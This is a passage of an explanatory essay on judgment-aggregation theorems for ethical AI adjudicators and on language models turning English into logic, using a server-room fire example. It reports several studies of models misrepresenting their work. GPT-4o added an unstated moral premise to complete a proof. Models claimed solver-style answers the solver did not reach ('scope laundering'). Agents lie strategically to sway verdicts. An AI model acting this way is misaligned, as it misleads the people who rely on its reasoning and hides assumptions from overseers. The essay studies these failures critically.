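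Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, drop anonymity and find that the only rules left are dictatorships and "inverse dictatorships", in which the group always contradicts one particular agent. They also prove a version that weakens systematicity to independence, so the rule can treat different statements differently, and adds unanimity, so the group must accept whatever every agent accepts. Only dictatorships meet these conditions, but this second result requires tighter logical connections between the statements than a principle and its clauses have.

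So some rules remain possible when a principle is made of clauses. Suppose the adjudicator accepts a clause only if every agent accepts it, and accepts the principle only if every agent accepts that too. This rule is independent, respects unanimity, has no dictator and always gives consistent results. It violates only systematicity, because one agent can make the group deny a clause but all of them must agree for the group to affirm it. In the server room, the rule keeps the gas off, but a single broken sensor can block the release indefinitely, even when the ward is on fire.

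### The two replies

Bringsjord and colleagues answer the objection from Arrow's theorem roughly as follows:

1. The theorem applies only if the agents do nothing but report preferences, and only if the agent overseeing them isn't a dictator.
2. Their agents also send formulas, with arguments for them.
3. Their adjudicator is in effect a dictator, though a benevolent one, or "philosopher king", that weighs the arguments.
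4. So the theorem doesn't apply.

Step 3 is wrong because Arrow's dictator is an agent whose own ranking is among those the rule combines, whereas the adjudicator contributes no ranking and only carries out the rule. Having the last word therefore doesn't make it a dictator in Arrow's sense. Nor does a dictator in that sense need to have power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a conformist on a committee of three who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest to him. Whatever he prefers has a majority, so he is technically a dictator even though he only follows others. Just before calling the adjudicator a philosopher king, Bringsjord and colleagues write that they took care not to make it "anything like a dictator". That description is more accurate, so the adjudicator must violate one of Arrow's other conditions or use information that his framework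 leaves out.

Their summary of the theorem also wrongly describes its conditions as desirable properties of the agents that send reports, when most of them are requirements on the rule.

Step 2 is true, but sending formulas doesn't help by itself. Dietrich and List derive Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties from their own theorem by treating a ranking as a set of claims such as "gas is better than mist". Preferences are then one kind of claim, and agents that report other kinds can meet the same difficulty, so any way to avoid it has to come from the arguments.

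The reply to the theorems about judgments relies on exactly that. With its implicit steps filled in, it runs:

1. Those theorems concern agents that report only which statements they accept.
2. The adjudicator's agents must also justify their statements, and the adjudicator has to take the justifications into account.
3. So it can reach different verdicts in two cases where the same agents accept the same statements.
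4. This breaks independence, and therefore systematicity.

This is a good argument about an adjudicator that weighs reasons, but the 2021 levels don't take reasons into account, so they don't supply step 3. The reply applies much better to the group's later system, which grades arguments by their premises.

### What each escape gives up

The table applies several ways of deciding to the three agents in the server room.

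| How the adjudicator decides | Verdict on the release | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on the clauses, then applies the principle | Permissible | Systematicity |
| Votes only on the principle | Impermissible | Completeness (no view on the clauses) |
| Accepts only what more than three quarters support | Impermissible | Completeness |
| Lets any agent veto a clause | Impermissible | Systematicity |
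| Always follows one agent | Impermissible | Anonymity |
| Compares the strength of arguments | Depends on the strengths | Independence |

Voting on the clauses lets the adjudicator explain its verdict, but the verdict depends on how someone divides the principle. Suppose an engineer merges the last two clauses into "only the gas can save the ward". Agent 2 rejects this because it thinks the fire won't reach the ward, and Agent 3 because it trusts the mist. The merged clause fails two to one, and the gas stays off, although no agent has changed its mind.

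List and Pettit point out that people may also disagree about which statements to treat as premises, and that premises that are not logically independent can produce the paradox among themselves. In *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and Mongin (2007) work out which logical connections leave only dictatorship, or rule by a few, even when the independence condition applies only to the premises.

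The three-quarters threshold in the table comes from a theorem of List's. If there are k statements to decide, accepting only those supported by more than (k − 1)/k of the agents can't produce a contradiction. Here k is 4, so all three agents must agree, and the only statement they all accept is that the release is impermissible. Such a high threshold suits a machine that must establish permissibility before acting. List and Pettit observe that in many other groups it would mean nothing ever got decided.

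Sometimes the adjudicator only has to give up the requirement to handle every combination of reports. Majority voting by an odd number of agents is consistent if the agents can be lined up so that, for each statement, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. The agent in the middle then agrees with every majority. Three smoke detectors that differ only in sensitivity can be lined up this way. The three agents in the table can't, because each is the lone dissenter on one clause and so would have to be at one of the line's two ends.

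### Argument strength can bring the paradox back

Dropping independence removes the obstacle that the theorems identify, but it doesn't guarantee a consistent result. Suppose the adjudicator gives each argument the strength of its weakest premise and accepts the stronger side, as in the group's later system:

| Clause | Best argument for | Best argument against |
|---|---|---|
| The room is empty | 2 | 1 |
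| The fire will reach the ward | 4 | 3 |
| The mist is too weak | 4 | 1 |

For each of the three clauses, the argument that it holds beats the argument that it fails. The argument that the release is permissible needs all three clauses, so it has strength 2. The argument that the release is impermissible needs only one clause to fail, and the strongest argument for such a failure has strength 3. If the adjudicator compares the complete arguments, it accepts every clause but rejects the release. If it settles the clauses first and discards the losing arguments, it permits the release with strength 2. The four rules for graded beliefs in the group's 2024 paper don't determine which procedure it should use. The engineer therefore faces the same choice between premises and conclusions, even without a vote.

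For this use, a cautious engineer might compare the finished arguments and then withdraw belief in the weaker clause. It seems unwise to discard an argument of strength 3 that the ward is safe before taking an action that would suffocate someone.

Strengths also have to mean the same thing whoever assigns them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, become compatible if agents grade options as "good", "acceptable" or "poor" instead of only ranking them. With an odd number of agents, one can rank the options by their median grades. But if agents may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, the grades carry no more information than rankings do, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies. An adjudicator that assigns 1 to hearsay and 4 to perception uses a common scale. One that accepts each agent's own estimate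 may be treating a 2 from a sensor that rates cautiously and a 3 from one that rates generously as comparable when they aren't.

### Do modal operators help?

Recording each report as an agent's belief keeps the reports consistent, but it doesn't avoid these theorems once the adjudicator forms its own view from those reports. Dietrich and List note that their results cover standard modal logics. Their results require that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. This isn't true of the graded calculus as a whole, but the clauses in the server room are connected only by "and".

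Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, ask what happens if every statement the group judges contains a modal operator. Write □p for "p holds at every place one step away". In one of their examples, a starting point leads to places 0 and 1 on a ring of six, and each place on the ring leads to the next. At the starting point, the formulas then mean:

- □p: p holds at places 0 and 1.
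- □□p: p holds at places 1 and 2.
- □□□p: p holds at places 2 and 3.

Anyone who accepts □p and □□□p must therefore accept □□p. Suppose one agent accepts all three formulas, a second accepts only □p, and a third accepts only □□□p. Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts □p and □□□p and rejects □□p.

Nagai and Ono prove that on rings of this kind, a rule that respects unanimity and treats statements and their negations alike must be a dictatorship. Their proof relies on possible worlds, which the cognitive calculi do not use, so it doesn't apply to them directly. The result still gives reason to doubt that modal language avoids the problem.

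They also give fast algorithms for sequential majority voting, a non-dictatorial method that takes the statements in order and follows the majority on each one unless that would contradict earlier decisions. In the server room example, the release is permitted if the clauses come first and forbidden if the principle does. When the principle comes first, the method must also reject whichever clause comes last, even though that clause has two votes.

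### Voting on arguments

The agents could instead vote on the arguments themselves. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (Awad, Booth and colleagues, 2014) studies agents that share one of Dung's graphs of arguments and attacks but evaluate it differently. Each agent accepts, rejects or stays undecided about each argument. A reasonable agent accepts an argument exactly when it rejects all the argument's attackers, and rejects the argument exactly when it accepts at least one of them.

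In an example murder case, evidence that the suspect was at the crime scene attacks the presumption of innocence and conflicts with evidence that he was at a party. If two of three detectives believe he was at the scene, voting on each argument sensibly leads the group to reject both the party evidence and the presumption of innocence.

It can also fail. Suppose two objections attack the argument for releasing the gas: someone is inside, and the mist would be enough. Each objection has a counterargument of equal standing, so an agent may reasonably accept or reject each objection.

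| | Someone is inside | The mist is enough | Release the gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Agent 2 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Agent 3 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Most votes | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The group rejects the release while also rejecting every objection to it. Awad and colleagues prove that no other voting rule that meets some basic conditions can fully avoid this kind of result, though they identify graphs on which voting argument by argument avoids it.

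Bringsjord and colleagues insist on keeping the steps inside arguments, but those steps would help here only if the adjudicator used them to decide which objection is sound.

A more cautious method is the "sceptical operator", one of three rules that *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2016) credits to Caminada and Pigozzi. It accepts or rejects an argument only if every agent does the same, so here it leaves all three arguments undecided.

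### Agents that argue strategically

So far every agent has reported honestly, but clause-by-clause voting gives Agent 1 a reason to lie. Agent 1 denies only that the room is empty, and the others outvote it. If it also falsely denies that the fire will reach the ward, that clause fails two to one and the gas stays off. Here the lie produces the verdict that all three agents think is right, but an agent that was wrong about the room could lie in the same way.

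Weighing arguments creates a different opportunity for manipulation. If the adjudicator accepts agents' own grades, one agent can present a rumour as a perception, graded 4, and override any number of honest reports graded 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a general link between breaking independence and openness to strategic voting, so an adjudicator that avoids the theorems by breaking independence is likely to be open to manipulation.

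The sceptical operator is safer against lying. *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)* (2016) finds that whether an agent can gain by lying under this operator depends on how agents measure the distance between the group's view and their own. Lies that do benefit the liar are "benevolent". The operator takes a side only where all the reports agree, so a lie can add a decision only if the other agents sincerely reported the same thing.

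An agent can also mislead by leaving things out. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2014) begins with a suspect whose identity card was found near a murder. He claims that someone stole it. Later he says he was at a facility at the time of the murder, but nobody can enter that facility without an identity card, so his alibi undermines his claim that the card was stolen.

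One of their formal examples fits the server room. An agent wants to prove that the room is empty, and it can argue either that the door counter reads zero or that the technician left through the loading hatch. If it uses the hatch argument, its opponent learns that the hatch is open and can reply that an open hatch and a warm shape on the camera suggest that someone has come in. The agent therefore does better to mention only the counter. In another example, a player must reveal everything because one of the player's rules blocks a step in the opponent's reply.

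At each turn, a player must decide whether some subset of its private rules, added to what is already public, proves its claim. With 30 private rules, there are over a billion subsets. A player can check any one subset quickly, but Governatori and colleagues prove that the whole problem is NP-complete. The proof assumes two players who take turns, share all the facts and the priorities among rules, and can hide rules but not invent them. It also assumes a simple defeasible logic, in which the time needed to draw all the conclusions grows in proportion to the number of rules. In a logic as expressive as DCEC, even checking a single move might never end.

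*Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) considers players who collude or spy on each other's arguments. If players may make only minimal moves, exploiting collusion is computationally harder than playing honestly under two of the standard ways of evaluating a graph, including the grounded one, and exploiting espionage is harder under a broader range of them. These results rest on a widely believed assumption in complexity theory.

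Neither kind of hardness protects an adjudicator much. Both concern the worst case, and an agent with a dozen rules can try all 4,096 subsets. An engineer who controls every agent has a better defence: making each one disclose all its rules. Governatori and colleagues point out that the game then takes a single move, since anyone can compute what the combined rules imply. A hospital could require such disclosure from its own sensors, but probably not from a contractor's.

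## Where do the premises come from, and can language models supply them?

Even if every agent discloses all its rules, an adjudicator's conclusions are only as good as the rules and facts it receives. In the Rensselaer group's case studies, people wrote most of these by hand. A working adjudicator would need to get formulas about the server room from its sensors, and formulas about carbon dioxide, breathing apparatus and serious risk from another source. Bringsjord and colleagues concede in their 2021 paper that they have solved neither problem. Researchers have since tried using language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write formulas and arguments.

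### From sensor readings to formulas

A thermal camera produces a grid of temperatures, but a prover takes statements such as Inside(p, room). Some program has to decide whether a warm patch is a single object, whether that object is a person, and whether someone standing in the doorway counts as inside. If it gets any of this wrong, the prover receives a false premise in the same form as a true one.

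Bringsjord and colleagues imagine a critic who calls perception the Achilles heel of their work. They agree that human-level perception in robots is "nearly at the level of science fiction". They reply that their agents start reasoning only after something else has turned sense data into formulas, a task the researchers leave to specialists in perception.

This division of labour is sensible, but the two sides still have to agree on how much inference a formula may contain. The radar agent in the hospital scenario reported that two people were planning an attack, which no radar can detect. If it had reported only two people beside a weapon-shaped object, the adjudicator could have inferred the planned attack, then withdrawn that inference when the drone saw that the object was a car engine.

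### Knowledge written by hand

The critic also complains that all of the adjudicator's knowledge appears "as if by magic", because people wrote it in advance. Bringsjord and colleagues first reply that they plan to connect their reasoners to ontologies and knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts and relations between kinds of things. For example, intelligence reports might show that an attack had a particular target, which would be hard to prove from sensor data.

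An ontology could supply the fire-suppression machine with the premise that carbon dioxide suffocates people. But people write ontologies too, and an ontology is unlikely to settle whether a technician who depends on a single air supply is at serious risk.

The second reply is that automated reasoning might produce new knowledge from what an agent perceives, which the group calls learning *ex nihilo*. But Robert, the dinner guest, could infer that his host was wealthy only because somebody had already supplied a rule about displays of wealth. Deduction derives what the premises imply, so it can't supply the first rule.

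Whoever writes the premises could keep facts separate from values. In *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025) propose one list of circumstances, such as "the patient is in critical condition", and another of moral objectives, such as "do no harm". They assign a probability to each circumstance and to the priority of each objective in that circumstance. A nurse could then correct the circumstances, and an ethics committee could correct the objectives. The arithmetic needs fixing, though, because it requires the probabilities of the circumstances to add up to 1, even when several circumstances can be true at once. In their hospital example, a patient can be in critical condition and also have a history of heart disease. If a machine gives each a probability of 0.9, the total is already 1.8.

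### A disagreement about how much to automate

In 2023 Bringsjord and Govindarajulu debated these questions with two other machine ethicists, Vivek Nallur of University College Dublin and Louise Dennis of the University of Manchester. The debate led to a joint paper by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu start from the claim that any artificial agent that is powerful, autonomous and intelligent is dangerous. Their remedy is the group's four-step method for making an ethical machine. They argue that machine learning alone cannot produce one, because ethical principles are statements, such as "premeditated murder is morally wrong", and applying one requires facts about the present case that no past data contain. This is a good argument that somebody has to state the principle, but it leaves open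 using a learned system to draft the statement or recognize the facts, since they rule out only relying exclusively on learning.

Their example sets the trolley switch case in a freight yard, where a robot governed by double effect diverts a runaway train from five robots to one. They consider such a system feasible today, but it depends mostly on the robot's perception. The robot must already have recognized that the train is out of control, predicted where it will go on each track, and counted the robots in its way.

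Dennis accepts that a prover may reason correctly, but points to errors in what she calls ethical knowledge engineering. Suppose a smart home has to turn on the lights so that a family can escape at night, and an engineer has listed using electricity as a harm. If the program also counts this harm as intended, double effect forbids turning on the lights. The engineer has to specify either that the harm is unintended or that using electricity isn't a harm. A prover wouldn't detect the mistake, because the conclusion follows from the entry.

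Her remedies include model checking, in which a program explores every path through a scenario to see whether a property always holds. Checking that the lights come on in every night-time fire would expose the faulty entry. She also wants benchmarks for ethical decisions. In 2023, the only ones available were small, ad hoc collections of examples.

Nallur objects to the method's first step, choosing an ethical theory, because several principles may apply to one case. He would have the machine follow whichever principle the people affected prefer for that kind of case. For example, a robot with a camera lets a caregiver look in on an elderly patient, who may want privacy in the bedroom. But somebody has to collect these preferences as further premises, and the caregiver and the patient may prefer different principles. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu admit that the main ethical theories contradict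 one another and say they have no finished solution.

All four agree that most current applications with ethical impact should use formal reasoning, backed by testing, consultation with stakeholders and monitoring after deployment. They are also extremely wary of letting machines make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, and note that some reportedly do so already. In 2021 Bringsjord and colleagues argued that nobody needed to take the threat of killer robots too seriously yet, in large part because the robots' perception was poor.

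Bringsjord and Govindarajulu state as a theorem that artificial moral agents already exist. Nallur and Dennis accept that this follows from the definitions, but doubt that the definitions capture what most writers mean by a moral agent. Like the objection about the lights, theirs concerns the proof's premises.

### From an English sentence to a formula

Translating ordinary language into formulas by program is known as autoformalization. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, give a language model the example "You must stop the car." The translation takes three steps:

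1. Let p stand for "you stop the car".
2. Read "must" as an obligation, which gives O(p).
3. Expand O(p) into a statement about possible worlds: in every world that is acceptable from this one, you stop the car.

The last step uses LogiKEy's method, so Isabelle/HOL can reason with the result. For instance, it can infer that you are permitted to stop the car. The formula doesn't record who "you" are or when you must stop, both of which DCEC would require.

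A translator can easily reverse the server-room rule "Releasing the gas is permitted only if the room is empty", because "only if" looks like "if". The correct formula is "if release is permitted, the room is empty", and the reversed one is "if the room is empty, release is permitted". Both are well formed, and Isabelle would accept either.

| Is the room empty? | Is release permitted? | English rule | Correct formula | Reversed formula |
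|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Allows this | Allows this | Allows this |
| Yes | No | Allows this | Allows this | Rules this out |
| No | Yes | Rules this out | Rules this out | Allows this |
| No | No | Allows this | Allows this | Allows this |

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a formula sound if it allows only what the user intended, and complete if it allows everything the user intended. The reversed formula is neither: if someone is in the room, the correct formula implies that the machine ought not to release the gas, while the reversed one implies nothing. If the room is empty, the reversed formula permits release even when there is no fire.

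No program can fully check a translation in this way, because only the user knows what the sentence was meant to say. A more powerful prover doesn't help either. Automated proof had advanced by October 2026, and *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a pipeline that extracts statements from informal mathematics, verifies the translations and proves them in the proof checker Lean, with people reviewing the work along the way. Such a prover might work faster, but it would still derive the wrong permission if it were given the reversed rule.

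Some partial checks exist. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) sorts translation errors into three kinds. The prover itself can often find syntax errors, such as missing brackets. To find contradictions, the method replaces the conclusion with "False" and tests whether the prover can still prove it. Overly broad quantifiers are harder to catch. "All animals are mammals" is false but well formed and consistent, so the method uses a language model to check it against general knowledge about the world.

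*Beyond LLM Judge* adds checks that catch errors missed by every language model judge. One substitutes numbers into a theorem, and another looks for theorems that are trivially true. The numerical check works only on statements that can be evaluated with numbers, so it can't test a statement like "nobody may be at serious risk".

### A proof that needs a new moral premise

Farjami and colleagues tested their system on 103 reasoning problems, 47 of them from bioethics. Each problem has premises, a conclusion and an explanation in English. A language model translates all three into a chosen logic, and Isabelle/HOL checks the syntax, looks for contradictions and searches for a proof. If the proof fails, the model uses the failed step to revise the explanation, up to three times. The table gives the share of problems that ended with a proof.

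| Logic | GPT-4o, all | GPT-4o, bioethics | DeepSeek, all | DeepSeek, bioethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 39.8% | 12.8% | 42.7% | 14.9% |
| Standard deontic logic | 77.7% | 76.6% | 76.7% | 68.1% |
| System E | 51.5% | 38.3% | 60.2% | 53.2% |
| Carmo and Jones's logic | 74.8% | 83.0% | 61.2% | 66.0% |

Carmo and Jones's logic separates what ideally ought to happen from what ought to happen once someone has violated a duty. First-order logic did best on the ten common-sense problems, where it succeeded 80% of the time with GPT-4o and 90% with DeepSeek. Syntax errors ranged from 1.9% to 19.4%, depending on the logic and the model. Newer models would probably make fewer.

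These figures measure how often the system found a proof, not how often it translated the English correctly. The difference matters in one bioethics problem, where a patient severely confused by fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises are that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good, and the conclusion is that one ought to treat the patient. The explanation is that the refusal was not an autonomous decision, so it no longer counts against treatment.

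Only Carmo and Jones's logic produced a proof, and only after GPT-4o had added a rule that the obligation to provide life-saving treatment "takes precedence" when a refusal is not autonomous. Many people would accept this rule, but it is a moral premise that wasn't in the problem, and the model added it to complete the proof. If the conclusion had been that one ought *not* to treat the patient, the model could have added the opposite rule, and the consistency check would have stopped it only if that rule contradicted the other premises. An adjudicator that used this method should show every added premise to a person before acting on the proof.

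### Unstated assumptions in contracts

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same problem in confidentiality agreements. A language model reads a clause and decides whether a second statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers relabelled several hundred examples from the ContractNLI dataset by strict logic. They changed 71 from "follows" to "neither", usually because the original label relied on something the contract didn't state.

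For example, one clause lets the recipient use information solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The statement that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, though most readers would assume it follows from the clause alone. Two trained annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement followed or merely seemed to.

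Wang and colleagues compared three methods. In the first, the model answers directly. In the second, it translates the text into first-order logic and then reports an answer as if it had run a solver. The third method actually runs a solver, Z3, which determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together.

| Model | Direct answer | Model reasons from formulas | Z3 reasons from formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
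| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

With Z3, two of the models scored below the 48% that a program would get by always answering "neither". Part of the reason is faulty code. After three repair attempts, 23.6% of DeepSeek's programs and 28.7% of Llama's were still invalid, while all of Claude's were valid.

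Every model scored higher when it reasoned from the formulas itself than when Z3 reasoned from them. But the models often gave an answer that Z3 did not reach from the same formulas. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. It affected between 15.3% and 52.5% of cases, though the highest figure falls to 28.6% without the invalid programs. The answer may be right because the model has filled a gap with a sensible assumption, but a person who reads the formulas can't find that assumption and so can't challenge it.

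Translation can also add assumptions explicitly. One clause requires each party to return "any and all materials" on request, and the question was whether the recipient may keep some information afterwards. The model's translation included axioms about permissions, duties to return materials and obligations that survive the contract. None of these had a basis in the clause, but Z3 treats them like any other premise.

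Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its answer, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. This would suit the server room well, because a safety officer could answer one question, such as whether breathing apparatus is enough to remove a serious risk, instead of reviewing hundreds of formulas.

Missing vocabulary can matter as much as missing assumptions. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates English into a logic of time, which can express statements such as "the alarm sounds until the room is empty". Several models propose formulas, and the program compares the formulas' meanings to guide the models toward one answer. It reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on the two strictest test sets, after its developers had removed 48.43% of the original benchmark data for being ambiguous or inconsistent. With driving laws, the main obstacle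 was that the system lacked basic terms for things the laws mention.

Companies already use this kind of translation. *VERAFI* (2025), a system for financial analysis, cites Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks as a practical deployment. VERAFI puts the translated rules into the model's prompt as guidance but doesn't check the finished answer against them, so the answer could still break a rule.

### Dilemmas from novels

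A solver can also test whether two duties conflict. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a language model extract dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. For each dilemma, the model wrote one formula for the situation and one for each duty. The solver, Z3, then checked whether either duty could be fulfilled in that situation, but not both. Of the 185 dilemmas, 156 passed.

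In the server room, the duties might be "release the gas" and "the technician survives", and the situation "if the machine releases the gas, the technician dies". The three formulas can't all be true, so Z3 accepts this as a dilemma. If the model left out the situation, Z3 would find that the machine can fulfil both duties and reject a real dilemma. In a separate batch of 130 invented dilemmas, 20 failed because both duties could be fulfilled, and seven of those had no description of the situation. A model could also wrongly add that there is no time to sound an alarm, and a conflict with an easy solution would then pass.

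De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that Z3 checks the formulas, not the story. The formulas also can't express that one duty outweighs another. The researchers suggest giving the duties weights, which someone would have to choose.

The researchers used the verified dilemmas to train a small language model to argue well, with the model judging its own arguments. The trained model was more consistent. On ambiguous dilemmas from another test, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But it also accepted the user's framing of a situation more often (7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The researchers' explanation is that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the premise that is easiest to find, which is the one in the user's question. Ethics has no automatic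 verifier that would penalize the model when that premise is false.

Translation into logic can also hide a model's inconsistency. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates models' moral answers into modal logic to look for contradictions. In one case, about honesty toward a mother with late-stage dementia, a model answered that the right choice depends on motivations and consequences. The translation represents both with a single symbol, so two answers that relied on opposite consequences could share the symbol and appear consistent.

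### Argument graphs built by language models

A language model can supply arguments for a graph instead of supplying formulas. In a method called ArgLLM, the model starts with a claim and writes arguments for and against it, then arguments for and against those. It gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1. A formula combines the strengths, and the system accepts the claim if its final strength is at least 0.5. *MArgE* (2025) extends this method to several language models.

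Suppose the claim is that someone is in the server room. The camera's argument supports it with strength 0.8, and the door counter's attacks it with strength 0.6. One common formula first multiplies together what each side's arguments leave in doubt, and then subtracts:

(1 − 0.6) − (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2

The result is positive, so it moves the claim's initial strength 20% of the way toward 1. If the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, it ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the system concludes that someone is inside. But if the model's first guess is 0.3, the claim ends at 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the system concludes that the room is empty. The same two arguments lead to opposite verdicts depending on the initial strength, which no argument supports.

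That first guess matters in practice. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested several methods on six sets of debates, including online discussions and US Supreme Court cases:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, one level of arguments | 65.69% |
| ArgLLM, two levels | 64.64% |
| Language model answers directly | 74.38% |
| Separate decision model answers directly | 76.99% |
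| Han and colleagues' method, two levels | 78.41% |

ArgLLM did worse than asking the model directly. Han and colleagues improved on ArgLLM by having the model write arguments from the viewpoint of each person in the debate, and by using the decision model's guess as the claim's starting score. Accuracy fell when they replaced that guess with a neutral 0.5. Their method beats the decision model's guess alone by only 1.42 percentage points, so the arguments seem to add little. These tests also measure how well a system predicts who won a debate or changed someone's mind, and the winner may have had the worse argument.

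Another of their methods, which is closer to the adjudicator's task, treats each piece of retrieved evidence as an argument and gives it a credibility score. When two pieces conflict, the more credible one attacks the other, and the program finds the grounded extension. A language model reads the evidence, the scores and the list of accepted items before answering. The method reached 87.5% on one fact-checking benchmark when the program removed the rejected evidence first.

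If two conflicting items have equal scores, however, neither attacks the other. Conflicting reports from a camera and a door counter with the same credibility would both enter the grounded extension, so the program would accept both that the room is occupied and that it is empty. The language model would then have to settle the conflict by itself. Making equally credible items attack each other would keep both out of the grounded extension and leave the question open.

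### When language models deliberate

Several language models could also discuss a dilemma before advising an adjudicator. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of three agents discuss moral dilemmas over several rounds and then reflect privately. The groups make more utilitarian judgments than the agents do alone. If such agents advised the machine in the server room, letting them talk first could make them more willing to sacrifice the technician, even though nobody had chosen a utilitarian principle or reported a new fact.

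*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) finds that the way agents exchange messages also affects the moral judgments of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on everyday dilemmas. The researchers sorted the values in the models' answers into 48 categories, narrowed down from 267. Three of the five raters who decided which values counted as moral were language models, so the categories may reflect some of the models' biases.

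A discussion can also lose evidence. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examines how facts drop out and positions converge as agents talk, using a dataset of ethical situations and a collection of news stories. It also tests the effect of a malicious agent spreading misinformation. The paper does not reject deliberation, but calls for evaluations that track whether evidence, uncertainty and legitimate disagreement survive it.

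An adjudicator could avoid counting the same evidence twice by recording what each agent believed, and why, before the discussion began. Suppose the microphone's agent first withholds judgment about the server room and later agrees with the camera's agent that someone is inside. Its agreement adds no evidence if it is based only on the camera's argument. But if the microphone's agent has noticed a cough beneath the fan noise, the adjudicator has a second, independent reason to keep the gas off.
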